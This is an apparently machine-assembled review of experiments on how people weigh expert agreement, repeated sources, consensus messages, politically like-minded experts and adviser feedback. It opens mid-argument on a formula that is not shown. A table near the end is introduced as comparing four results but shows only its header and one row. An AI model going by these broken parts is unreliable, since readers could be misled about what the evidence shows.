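Experts can also share a mistake without copying one another, for example if they all rely on the same faulty data. Most experts in a field have read the same textbooks and journals, so their agreement is usually weaker evidence than this formula implies.

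### What people infer from agreement

Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, imagine someone in ancient Greece hearing Eratosthenes claim that the earth is 252,000 stades (about 40,000 kilometres) around. A listener who knew nothing about him or his methods might dismiss him as a crank. But if other scholars had separately arrived at similar figures, the listener could reasonably conclude that the figure was about right and the scholars must be good at measuring the earth.

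Their simulations supported both conclusions under a wide range of conditions, as long as the informants were independent and unbiased. Agreement was always better evidence that an answer was right than that the informants were competent, because incompetent informants can be right by luck.

When informants agree, people are more confident about the answer and consider the informants more competent, even if they know nothing else about them. In the first of six experiments in *How wise is the crowd*, 200 people in the United Kingdom saw three or ten players' estimates of an unknown quantity between 1,000 and 2,000. Participants rated their confidence in their own guess at 4.56 out of 7 when the estimates were close together and 3.19 when they were far apart. They also rated the players' competence higher when the estimates were close together (4.75 compared with 3.52).

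In another experiment, three players each chose one of three options, and participants estimated the probability that a particular player was right. The estimates were lowest when the other two players had both chosen a different option, and rose by about 17 percentage points for each step towards complete agreement. Under the researchers' model, the increase should have been larger, so participants gave agreement too little weight when they knew the players had answered separately.

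Participants were slightly more confident when three players with similar estimates had discussed the game at length than when the players had worked alone. This may be sensible, since groups often do better on such tasks after a discussion.

Participants gave agreement less weight when the experts shared a financial interest. When independent experts made similar predictions about a stock's value, participants rated the predictions 1.88 points more accurate on a seven-point scale than when the predictions differed. The increase was only 0.89 points when all three experts owned the stock and would profit if people believed in that value. However, experts who all benefit from the same prediction are likely to agree whether or not it is accurate, so participants probably still gave their agreement too much weight.

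### The illusion of consensus

A single source can also create the appearance of wide agreement. In a 2018 study of 45 blogs that denied climate science, Harvey and colleagues found that about 80% relied on the same blog, whose author had done no relevant research. Someone who read several of these blogs might have thought that many people had researched the subject.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people take this kind of repetition into account. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, while others read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. The rest read one article on each side. All participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that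 the economy would improve.

For this and four similar experiments, the table shows how much higher the ratings were from people who read four articles in favour than from those who read one.

| Topic | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| A Swedish tax policy, in student essays | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, after recalling the sources | +14 | +11 |
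| Japan's economy, among people who had said that different sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
| A bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

On economic topics, a repeated source was nearly as persuasive as four separate ones. Participants could usually identify the sources they had read about, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition. The student essays were meant to rule out the possibility that people trusted journalists to have checked their source.

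In their main analyses, Yousif and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of agreement on economic topics. The results of the third experiment, in which participants had to recall the sources before giving their ratings, were less clear. When the researchers left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, a repeated source was significantly less persuasive than four separate ones, though still more persuasive than a single article. They got the same result when they repeated the experiment, so thinking about the sources first may lead people to discount repetition a little. The main analyses could also have missed a small amount of discounting, because the first experiment had only about 80 people in each group and a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 6 points. The fourth result in the table is even less certain because it compares only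 about 80 people in total, and a study of that size would detect a true 6-point difference only about a quarter of the time. People who said they preferred different sources may therefore have followed that preference to some extent.

In the bear experiment, by contrast, participants gave little weight to repetition when several articles relied on the same student's report about whether there was a bear at the school. They apparently understood that a journalist who had not been there could add nothing to what the student had seen.

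### When people do discount repetition

Other researchers have also found that people sometimes discount a majority whose members did not form their opinions separately. In five experiments by Mercier and Miton (2019), cited by Pfänder and colleagues, participants gave a majority less weight when its members had all relied on the same hearsay, witnessed the same event or had the same motive. But they did not discount a majority whose members tended to think alike, although such people may well make the same mistakes.

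Mercier and Miton's explanation is that people are good at spotting kinds of dependence that humans have faced throughout their evolution, such as rumours. This doesn't fully explain the illusion of consensus, since four articles that cite one economist are also hearsay. Readers may think journalists choose whom to cite, and so take repeated citation as a sign that an expert is good.

People can be justified in trusting an expert's claim more when others repeat it. Suppose an expert is right 70% of the time, and three journalists separately check her claim before repeating it. If each would repeat a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, three repetitions multiply the odds that she is right by (0.8 / 0.4)³ = 8. The odds rise from 7:3 to 56:3, a probability of about 95%. If the journalists repeat everything they hear, the probability stays at 70%. So whether people are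 wrong to be impressed by repetition depends on how much checking they can expect.

People may also doubt that experts who seem independent really are, since several economists, for example, could be using the same data. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes research by Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues in which the illusion weakened when participants learned how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. This suggests people value independence more when they have a reason to believe the experts are independent.

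Even then, many people pay little attention to it. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) analysed the responses of 75 people who each judged 60 claims, one of which was that narcissists are more politically engaged. For each claim, participants saw mock social media posts from four users, who either disagreed with one another, agreed and cited different sources, or agreed and cited the same source. Each user explained how the source had persuaded them, to make its influence clear.

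Almost everyone moved further towards the users' view when all four agreed, especially on claims that had a true answer. Only about a third of participants responded differently to shared and separate sources, and a quarter of those found shared sources more persuasive. Averages therefore hide differences between people. Some may consider a source more reliable if it has convinced several others.

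Repetition also seems to lose its effect if it goes on long enough. In two experiments that Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues report in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, participants first saw one post for and one against genetically modified crops. They then saw nine more posts on one side, in groups of three. For some participants, each of these posts cited a new expert, and for others, they all cited the same one. After the first three, confidence had risen by similar amounts in both cases. It then kept rising for participants who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one.

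The result was similar whether the posts supported the crops (132 people) or opposed them (146 people). Since both groups saw the claim equally often, boredom with the claim cannot explain the difference. But the researchers had excluded about one participant in nine, mostly for failing memory tests about the posts. People who forget the experts' names are probably less likely to notice that one kept returning. The experiments also used only one topic, on which few people have strong opinions.

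### Telling people that scientists agree

In experiments on scientific disputes, Johnson, Mayorga and Dieckmann found that the majority position was among the cues that most influenced which side people believed. Campaigns try to use this by telling people what share of scientists accept a claim. Such a message can affect how much agreement people think there is, what they believe about the claim itself, or both.

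*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments about climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Seeing one message about the scientific consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a message would estimate agreement to be higher than 71% of those who did not, but would believe the facts more strongly than only 55% of them. The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food.

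In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told participants how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The study included 10,527 people, whose initial estimates of that share were 12 percentage points too low on average. Reading that the true figure is 97% raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations. Their belief in climate change and its human causes rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. The samples were not representative, as 68% of participants had a university degree.

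The effect on estimates may look large partly because someone who has just read "97%" can repeat the number without trusting it. The small effect on belief may be reasonable. These participants already thought that about 85% of climate scientists agreed, so the correct figure gave them little reason to change their minds, particularly if they assumed that the scientists had influenced one another. Some people may also doubt that the scientists in the count are real experts. Kahan and colleagues found in 2011 that this judgment depends partly on a person's values.

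Alternatively, people may not know what scientific agreement involves. Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change* describes an experiment in which van Stekelenburg and colleagues explained to people what a scientific consensus is, then told them what most scientists think. This helped correct false beliefs about the safety of genetically modified food but was less effective for climate change.

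Supporters of these messages argue that small changes in belief can still matter. According to the gateway belief model, correcting people's estimates of scientific agreement leads to smaller changes in their beliefs and worries, which then increase their support for public action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that highlighting the consensus on climate change increases this support. Since Većkalov and colleagues found no direct effect on support, any increase from a single message is probably very small.

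### Visible disagreement

News reports often quote one expert who makes a claim and another who disputes it, which can make a lopsided debate look even. If 97% of scientists in a field agree, two of them chosen at random will disagree only about 6% of the time.

*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports three experiments on whether it matters who disagrees with a scientist. Participants were 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australians recruited online. Each read 16 short news articles in which a scientist reported a real finding, such as that moonlit nights lure a species of bird to higher altitudes, and a critic called it debatable. The critic had the same academic rank as the scientist but worked either in a relevant field, such as evolutionary ecology, or in a different one, such as microbiology. Half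 of the critics had a vested interest, such as working for a maker of weight-loss pills.

The table shows average ratings from 0 to 10.

| Participants | Trust in the scientist: critic from relevant field, other field | Belief in the claim: critic from relevant field, other field |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.83, 6.54 | 5.54, 6.19 |
| International sample | 6.03, 6.55 | 5.94, 6.24 |
| Australian sample | 6.55, 7.05 | 6.37, 6.83 |

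In each of three experiments, criticism reduced trust in a scientist more when the critic came from a relevant field, with effect sizes between 0.14 and 0.39. The critic's field affected trust mainly among participants who scored higher on tests of scientific knowledge or reasoning.

A critic's vested interest had less influence. Students trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a vested interest (6.32 compared with 6.05), but neither of the other groups did. Australian participants also rated the critics, and trusted those with a vested interest about a point less. They apparently noticed the interest but did not conclude that the criticism was weaker. However, some of these interests were only a commitment to a rival theory, which is a much weaker reason to dismiss a critic than a financial interest.

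Every article included a critic, so these experiments cannot show how much trust the scientist lost through the disagreement itself. The average effect may be small, since the meta-analysis by Guo and colleagues found no significant effect of expert disagreement on credibility. In earlier surveys about scientific forecasts, people with less education were more likely to blame experts' disagreement on incompetence, while those with more education tended to attribute it to the complexity of the subject, chance or bias.

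## What happens when an expert shares the listener's politics or opposes them?

On a divisive issue, laypeople tend to trust an expert who agrees with them more than a better-qualified one who disagrees, although they still take qualifications into account. Part of this preference is defensible, because someone with good reasons for a belief has some reason to think better of people who share it. But in one pair of experiments, Americans thought people who shared their politics were better at classifying shapes, a task unrelated to politics.

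### A physician and an engineer on abortion

In their third study, in May 2025, Güngör and colleagues recruited 1,776 Americans, about half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Each read one Wikipedia-style biography of a fictional researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. In some versions, the researcher had studied medicine, started publishing on abortion straight after graduating and written two earlier books. In others, the researcher had studied mechanical engineering, worked at a consulting company for ten years and taken up the subject only three years before the best-seller. The biography also described the researcher as pro-choice or pro-life, or omitted their views.

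Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale. When they did not know the researcher's views, they gave the physician 4.92 and the engineer 3.98, so qualifications raised trust by about 0.9 points. Agreement raised trust in the engineer by about 1.1 points, to 5.05, which is about what the physician scored when participants did not know his or her views. Disagreement lowered trust in the physician by about 0.9 points, to 4.01, about the same as the engineer's score when views were unknown. The gap between an expert who agreed and one who disagreed was therefore about twice as large as the gap between a qualified expert and an unqualified one. The effect size (eta squared) was 0.195 for views and 0.075 for expertise.

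Qualifications mattered about equally whether the researcher agreed with participants, disagreed or had no stated view. UC Irvine's press article about the study, *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose*, says that participants trusted a doctor with the "wrong" opinion no more than an engineer, which was true only of an engineer whose views they did not know. If the effects of qualifications and agreement simply add up, an engineer who disagreed would have scored about 3.1, well below the physician who disagreed.

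Pro-choice and pro-life participants did not differ significantly in how much they favoured researchers who agreed with them. The preference was stronger among people who were more confident in their views, thought their views superior to other people's or regarded abortion as a matter of core moral belief. But these people distinguished between the physician's and the engineer's credentials as well as anyone else did.

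In the first of the three studies, people had not rated an expert's political preferences as especially relevant. They may not have known how much politics influenced them, or may not have wanted to admit it. Participants in the abortion experiment also thought a researcher who agreed with them had a more relevant academic background and had studied the topic longer. These effects were much smaller than the effect on trust, but they suggest how people could favour a like-minded expert and still believe they were judging by qualifications.

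Studying abortion probably makes agreement look more important than it usually is. The researchers chose it because most people already have a view, and much of the dispute is about values. Readers who put less trust in an expert who disagrees with them may be rejecting her moral judgment rather than her knowledge of medicine. The gap between the effects of views and expertise was largest in ratings of trustworthiness, which fits this interpretation.

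### Who counts as an expert

Disputes about risk are more clearly about facts. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) studied disputes over climate change, nuclear waste disposal and laws that let people carry concealed handguns. They showed about 1,500 Americans descriptions of fictional scientists with excellent credentials, such as a doctorate from a leading university. Participants read an extract from each scientist's book that presented the risk as either high or low, then said whether they considered the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

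The answers depended heavily on whether the scientist's position suited the participant's values. People who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were more likely to recognise a scientist as an expert on climate change if he called the risk low, while people who favoured equality and collective action were more likely to do so if he called it high. The scientist's credentials were the same in both versions.

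If people judge real scientists in this way, they may underestimate how many experts disagree with them. Suppose 90 out of 100 scientists think something is dangerous and 10 think it is safe. A listener who thinks it is safe might accept all 10 scientists on her side as experts but only 30 of the other 90. She would then conclude that 75% of experts, rather than 90%, think it is dangerous.

Kahan and colleagues went further and predicted that telling the public about a scientific consensus would push opposing groups further apart. *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017) replies that this has mostly not happened. Its writers were defending their own work against Kahan's criticism, but the experiments described earlier support them, because consensus messages made people slightly more likely to believe the scientists. People may find it easier to reject one expert whose view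 they dislike than a consensus of thousands.

Kahan and colleagues randomly varied the scientist's position, but *Ideologically-Driven Perception of Claims and Experts* did not. Its 1,054 American participants judged four claims, each made by an expert from either commercial or basic research. Liberals gave higher accuracy ratings than conservatives to the claims that immigration is not connected to crime, that humans cause climate change and that genetically modified organisms are safe to eat. Because the experts never took the opposite side, this difference could reflect trust in experts, agreement with the claims or both.

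### Advice about shapes

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether political agreement affects trust when the question has nothing to do with politics. American participants judged whether coloured shapes were "blaps". They thought they could learn a rule, but the classification was random, so they could only guess. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would interest young people in politics.

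After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four sources. They believed the sources were earlier participants, but they were computer programs. Two sources agreed with them on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. In each pair, one source judged 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%. Participants saw each source judge 20 shapes and learned after each one whether the source had been right.

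They then judged 120 more shapes without being told the correct answers. For each shape, they chose one of two sources to consult and could change their answer after seeing the source's. Each of the four sources was available for half of the shapes, so participants with no preference would have chosen each one 25% of the time. The table shows the results of the first experiment, with 97 people, and a replication with 101.

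| Source | Competence rating out of 100: first, second | Share of choices: first, second | Answers changed after disagreement: first, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% | 62%, 58% |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% | 57%, 45% |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% | 58%, 52% |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% | 42%, 41% |

In both experiments, participants thought a source who shared their politics but was only guessing was better with shapes than a source who opposed their politics but was usually right. They also consulted the like-minded guesser more often, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment (*p* = 0.038, compared with 0.11 in the second). Marks and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that people turn to the like-minded over those with more expertise.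 Both experiments do show that political agreement made a source more popular overall.

Participants seem to have used the advice more sensibly. They changed their answers at least as often for an accurate source who opposed their politics as for one who shared their politics but was only guessing. But they heard only from sources they had chosen, and only 70 people in the first experiment and 75 in the second had consulted all four sources and received a contrary answer from each. These comparisons therefore cannot show how much political agreement would have influenced people who had no choice of adviser.

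The researchers also selected participants in a way that may have enlarged the effect. To reach the second stage, people had to correctly identify the sources more similar to them in at least 11 of 12 comparisons. About 37% failed in the first experiment and 46% in the second. They did not have to show that they knew which sources were accurate, so the final sample may have paid unusually close attention to politics.

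### Is it reasonable to trust experts who agree?

A layperson who is fairly sure of something can use it to test an expert, much as young children test speakers with words they already know. Suppose that a listener is 95% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. Reliable experts give the right answer 90% of the time, and unreliable ones are right half of the time. From the listener's point of view, a reliable expert will agree with her with probability

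0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86,

while an unreliable one will agree with probability 0.5. Agreement is therefore evidence of reliability. Suppose she initially thinks that 80% of physicians and 40% of engineers who write about the question are reliable. After hearing their answers, she should estimate the probability that each is reliable as

engineer who agrees: 0.4 × 0.86 / (0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

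physician who disagrees: 0.8 × 0.14 / (0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

She would now trust the two equally, without any bias in her reasoning. If she were only 60% sure of her own answer, the figures would be 0.44 for the engineer and 0.77 for the physician, so the physician's training would count for much more than his disagreement. The calculation also predicts that more confident people will favour like-minded experts more strongly, as they did in the abortion experiment. Research on political bias faces a similar difficulty. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* explains that people who dismiss unwelcome information may simply find it untrustworthy given what they already know, so dismissing it does not prove that they are protecting their views.

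This defence works only if the listener's confidence is justified. If half of a population is 95% sure the answer is yes and the other half is 95% sure it is no, one half is wrong. That half will judge experts against a false belief and trust the reliable ones less.

A reasonable listener should also become less sure of her own opinion when a good expert disagrees. In the example, the physician has an 82% chance of being right (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). After hearing him disagree, the listener's confidence should fall from 95% to about 81%. Someone who trusts the physician less but stays just as sure of her own opinion has made only one of the two justified changes. The abortion experiment did not measure whether participants' opinions changed.

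As with agreement among experts, a listener's agreement with an expert is evidence of the expert's accuracy only if the two reached their opinions independently. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain that two people who are both better than chance will agree more often if they are more accurate, because both tend towards the correct answer and their separate errors make them disagree. If a listener is right 71% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on about 63% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on about 54%. This no longer holds if both got their opinions from the same party or television channel, and an adviser who tells listeners what they want to hear will seem especially accurate.

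Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which a source's agreement with a participant was no evidence of its truthfulness. Suppose a participant thinks a crime figure is equally likely to be above or below 40, and a source tells her it is above 40. To her, a truthful source had a 50% chance of saying this, and so did a source that always says the opposite of the truth, so the message should not change her view of which kind of source it is. But people considered sources more truthful when the message suited their politics, on topics that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. People therefore seem to prefer congenial sources partly because of what they want to believe.

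The defence also fails to explain the shape task. Even if participants started with the idea that people with sensible politics are cleverer in general, and so probably better with shapes, they then saw the accurate opponent judge about 16 of 20 shapes correctly and the like-minded guesser about 10. Each extra correct answer multiplies by 4 (0.8/0.2) the odds that the opponent was the 80% source and the other was guessing, rather than the reverse. A lead of six answers multiplies those odds by 4⁶, or about 4,100. A participant who initially thought the like-minded source ten times more likely to be the good one should still have ended up strongly preferring the opponent.

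That calculation assumes that participants remembered what they saw, and many probably did not. They followed four sources, identified only by pictures of animals, across 160 shapes and political statements. Their ratings differed by only four to seven points between sources whose true accuracy differed by 30 percentage points. People who could not remember how accurate each source had been may have relied on a general belief that like-minded people are more competent. This would still be over-trust, but it would not require a wish to favour their own side.

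### Agreement, party and wider group identity

An expert can agree with a listener about an issue, belong to the same party, or share a wider identity such as nationality. These give the listener different reasons for trust. Agreement about nuclear waste may be evidence that the expert understands it. Shared party membership is a reason to trust the expert only if the party's supporters tend to be better informed on the subject, or if the listener thinks opponents would mislead her. Marks and colleagues never told participants which party a source supported, so they measured the effect of agreeing on many issues rather than the effect of a party label.

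Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, paid Americans to judge whether news headlines on nonpolitical subjects were accurate, and gave them accurate information from a Democrat or a Republican. Democrats were less influenced by the information when it came from a Republican, but Republicans showed no such bias. Increasing the reward for accuracy did not reduce the Democrats' bias, as it should have if people simply dislike taking advice from opponents. Democrats wrongly believed that other Democrats were better at the task, which suggests that their bias was a sincere mistake.

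This result fits the shape experiments, in which participants' mistaken ratings of competence fully explained why like-minded sources had more influence. But the ratings only partly explained whom participants chose to consult, so people may also find it more pleasant to hear from someone who shares their politics. The lack of bias among Republicans contrasts with the abortion experiment, in which both sides behaved alike. Republicans may care less about party when the subject isn't political, but one study isn't enough to establish that.

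In *Partisanship and Social Learning* (2022), American participants followed the beliefs of groups from their own party and of groups with members from both parties, but were less willing to consult or follow groups from the other party. A panel of experts from both parties might therefore keep the trust of listeners who would reject a panel from the other party.

Group identities other than party also affect whose advice people take. *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* cites research by Van Swol and colleagues in which people took less advice from members of another group than from members of their own. People can also favour advisers who agree with them without knowing anything about the advisers' identities. Jaquiery and Yeung had people compare numbers of dots or date historical events with help from computerised advisers. Without feedback, participants tended to choose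 advisers who agreed with them, although they varied widely when choosing between one who agreed with them and one who was accurate. Neither task involved politics, so some of the preference for like-minded experts may come from a more general habit of judging advisers by one's own answers.

Most of the evidence on politics comes from the United States, where researchers can sort most people into two opposing camps. Party may matter less in countries where several parties compete and voters feel close to more than one. However, *Politically Contaminated Clothes, Chocolates, and Charities* describes dislike of political opponents as high in Sweden too, and examines how people distance themselves from neutral products that supporters of another party like. This does not show that Swedes would distrust a doctor who voted for a party they oppose.

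### What weakens the preference

People can learn to trust an accurate political opponent if they see clear enough evidence of that accuracy. Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023), in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, had Democrats and Republicans revise their estimates over several rounds, using information from a member of either party. Participants initially gave more weight to information from their own party, especially if they liked its supporters much more than the other party's. As they learned which sources were reliable, this bias shrank or reversed. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), a later version with three experiments, reports that people learned equally well whether the information was political or neutral, and whether they were paid for accuracy or not.

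These results are hard to reconcile with those of the shape experiments, in which participants also saw who was right. The results may differ because reliable sources were harder to identify in the shape experiments, where participants had to keep track of four sources at once. Participants in *Facts Over Partisanship* learned less when the sources' reliability was more uncertain.

Corrections may also change people's beliefs about a claim without changing their opinion of its source. In two experiments in *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments*, 735 people judged political headlines from a reliable source and an unreliable one, and saw a fact-check after each headline. They revised their beliefs about the headlines almost as much as they should have. But they were slower to revise their trust in the sources, especially when they knew the sources' politics or when the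 fact-checks contradicted their own side. Someone could therefore accept several corrections and still believe the next false headline from the same source.

Politics can matter less when people have other sources of reliable information. When participants in *Partisanship and Social Learning* had such a source, they became much less likely to consult other people of any party, which suggests that they had been looking for correct answers rather than trying to show loyalty. Experts can also reduce the effect of politics by acknowledging uncertainty. In the experiments by Dries and colleagues described earlier, people's prior beliefs had less influence on their trust in a scientific institute when it did so.

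Güngör and colleagues suggest holding experts to account when they speak outside their field. Their results give some reason to think this would help, because people trusted the engineer less than the physician even when the engineer agreed with them. But in that experiment, lacking the right training lowered trust in a researcher by about 0.9 points, and agreeing with the reader was enough to offset that loss.

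## Do people learn which adviser to follow once they see results?

People usually come to prefer the more accurate adviser if they see each adviser's answers beside the correct ones. When results are harder to compare, many stay with a poor adviser they chose at first, especially one who makes the same mistakes they do. Even people who correctly rank advisers by accuracy may keep following one who is only guessing.

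### Advisers who only guess

Leong and Zaki (2017), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, had 26 people bet on three fictional financial advisers. The advisers predicted whether an invented stock would rise or fall. One was right 75% of the time, one 50% and one 25%. Before each prediction, participants bet that it would be right or wrong. They then saw the prediction and what the stock did. They made 36 bets on each adviser, winning or losing 10 cents each time. At the end, they estimated how often each adviser had been right.

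| Adviser's true accuracy | Share of bets that he would be right | Participants' estimate of his accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84% | 81% |
| 50% | 67% | 58% |
| 25% | 23% | 21% |

Participants ranked the advisers correctly and recognised the one who was usually wrong. Their main mistake was to over-trust the adviser who was guessing. When they later predicted another stock themselves, they followed his recommendations 68% of the time. Leong and Zaki suggest that financial gurus keep their followers because of the same mistake. Investors would notice a guru who was nearly always wrong, but most gurus perform at about the level of chance.

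The mistake cost participants little, however. Betting on the guesser cost nothing on average, because betting against him was no better. Following his recommendations did cost money, because participants could have used the stock's recent movements to predict correctly about 60% of the time. But always following him instead would have cost only about $1.44 over the 72 predictions that came with his advice. People might learn faster with their savings at stake.

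### Why first impressions last

Leong and Zaki propose that people expect advisers to be good and then give too little weight to their mistakes. Participants' bets suggest that they initially expected an adviser to be right about 62% of the time. In simulations, a learner who started with this expectation but gave every result its proper weight was as likely to bet against the guesser as for him after about 20 predictions.

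In their model, someone who expects an adviser to be right more than half of the time treats each mistake partly as if it were a success. The size of this bias is the difference between the expected accuracy and 50%, which is 0.12 for someone who expects 62%. If an adviser's true accuracy is *a*, the probability of a mistake is 1 − *a*, but the biased learner instead uses

0.12 × *a* + 0.88 × (1 − *a*).

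Suppose she is deciding whether an adviser is right 75% or 25% of the time. The worse adviser is three times as likely to make a mistake (0.75 / 0.25), but she treats a mistake as only about 2.2 times as likely to come from him (0.69 / 0.31). She gives correct predictions their full weight, so each one triples the odds that he is the better adviser. One correct prediction and one mistake should cancel out, but together they raise her odds by a factor of about 1.35. After ten of each, her odds would be about 20 times higher, although he was right only half the time. The effect would be larger in the full model, where the bias grows as her opinion of him improves.

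This model fitted the bets of 19 of the 26 participants better than a model of an unbiased learner did. But its advantage was small. It gave the bets people made an average probability of 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the unbiased model, so the data favour this explanation without ruling out others.

A second experiment used star ratings to change what people initially expected of the advisers. The researchers told the 30 participants that the ratings reflected the advisers' past performance. One adviser had three stars and another had two, but both were right half of the time. Participants followed the three-star adviser's recommendations 74% of the time and the two-star adviser's 48%. At the end, they estimated that the three-star adviser had been right 57% of the time and the two-star adviser 50%. It made sense to use the ratings at first, but their influence should have faded as participants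 saw more results.

### An expert against a charlatan

Leong and Zaki's participants placed their bets before they saw the advice, so they had little chance to judge an adviser by whether he agreed with them. In most real disputes, people already have an opinion. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues studied this situation in *The Expert and the Charlatan* (2020), with 272 students at the universities of York and Southampton.

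The students answered 11 multiple-choice questions on economic policy. The researchers had chosen questions on which at least 70% of a group of academic economists agreed on the answer. After each answer, students saw the suggestions of two computerised advisers. The "Expert" was right about 85% of the time in most sessions and 70% in a few. The "Charlatan" always gave the most popular answer from an earlier group of laypeople, which was right for six of the 11 questions. Students knew how accurate the two advisers were, but not which was which.

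They then chose one adviser to answer all the questions for them, and in most sessions they earned money for each correct answer. Only 15% chose the Expert. In a second experiment, the researchers explained how the Charlatan picked its answers, and 28% chose the Expert. The difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant.

The explanation should have helped much more. On average, 63% of the earlier group had given the most popular answer, so a typical student could expect to agree with the Charlatan on about 63% of questions. Students in the first experiment were right 47% of the time. If there are four options and the Expert is right 85% of the time, such a student will agree with the Expert on only about

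0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 / 3 ≈ 43%

of questions. The second term covers cases where both pick the same wrong answer. A student who understood this would choose the adviser who agreed with her less often, unless she expected to get more than about 73% of the questions right herself.

The students then went through the questions again. They learned the correct answer after each one and could switch advisers whenever they liked. By the end, 46% chose the Expert in the first experiment and 52% in the second. Feedback clearly helped, but it should have persuaded almost everyone. Each time only one adviser is right, the odds that he is the Expert rise by a factor of

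(0.85 × 0.45) / (0.15 × 0.55) ≈ 4.6.

The Expert could expect to finish about three correct answers ahead of the Charlatan, a lead that would turn even odds on which adviser was the Expert into about 100 to 1. In some sessions, the Charlatan matched or beat the Expert by luck. Even when the researchers excluded those sessions, fewer than 60% of students chose the Expert on the last two questions.

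Some of the slow learning may have been due to forgetting, however. The feedback showed students the correct answer and the answer of the adviser they had chosen, but they had to remember what the other adviser had suggested earlier. A student who chose the Charlatan would therefore see its mistakes but might not realise that the Expert had been right.

Students also differed in how much they favoured their first choice. The researchers could predict about 84% of decisions by assuming that students counted each adviser's correct answers and gave their first choice some extra credit. About half of the students gave little extra credit and switched fairly quickly, while a few never switched.

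### When people know their own scores

Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *'Identify the Expert'*, tested whether people would choose better if they were aware of how little they knew. They recruited 600 people who matched the population of England and Wales in age and sex. The advisers answered ten questions with two options each. The Expert was always right, while the other adviser, now called the Populist, gave the most popular answers and was right on only four. Participants knew all this except which adviser was which. Choosing the Expert earned them £3.15 instead of £1.05.

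Among people who saw only their own answers and the advisers' answers, 32.5% chose the Expert. Among those who also learned how many questions they had answered correctly, 42% did. In a third group, who saw another person's answers and score instead of their own, 34% did.

Anyone who knows a participant's score can usually identify the Expert without knowing any economics. Because the Expert is always right, he agrees with the participant on exactly as many questions as she answered correctly. Suppose she scored four, and one adviser agreed with her on four questions and the other on eight. The adviser who agreed on four is the Expert. This method fails only if both advisers agreed with her equally often. Excluding those cases, 46% of people who knew their own score chose the Expert, as did 38% of those who saw someone else's.

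Most people chose the adviser who agreed more often with the answers in front of them. Leaving out ties, 85% did so when they did not know their own score, 63% when they did, and 68% when they saw another person's answers. Pride is unlikely to be the main reason, since people made the same mistake with someone else's answers. Overconfidence probably explains part of it, because learning their own score made people choose the Expert more often, but that increase was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

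When participants had no score to go on, preferring the adviser who agreed with them was more reasonable than it looks. The researchers calculated which adviser each participant should have chosen, given the confidence they had stated in each answer. By this calculation, only 28.5% should have chosen the Expert. Participants often reasoned soundly from wrong answers they were confident in. On one question, two thirds of all participants gave the wrong answer and said they were at least 70% sure of it.

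These results apply to subjects on which popular opinion is often wrong. Most people gave the wrong answer to six of the ten questions, and on those six they did worse than chance. On a subject where laypeople are usually right, an adviser's agreement with them would be a better sign of accuracy.

### When people do choose the accurate adviser

People chose much better in an experiment by Jaquiery and Yeung, which made the feedback easy to use. Participants placed historical events on a timeline, with help from two advisers. One adviser's answers were on average 4 years from the truth. The other's were about 4 years from the participant's own guess but 16 years from the truth. After 10 to 15 questions with each adviser, participants could choose which one to consult. Those who had seen the correct date next to the advice after each question chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time, compared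 with 49% for those who had not seen the correct dates. This difference is large (*d* = 1.03), but it comes from only 60 people.

The table compares this result with three others. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, some people did the task with feedback and others did it without. For Alysandratos and colleagues' experiments, the figures come from the same students before and after feedback.

| Experiment | Chose the more accurate adviser without feedback | With feedback |
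|---|---|---|
| Jaquiery and Yeung: accurate adviser or one who agrees | 49% | 83% |
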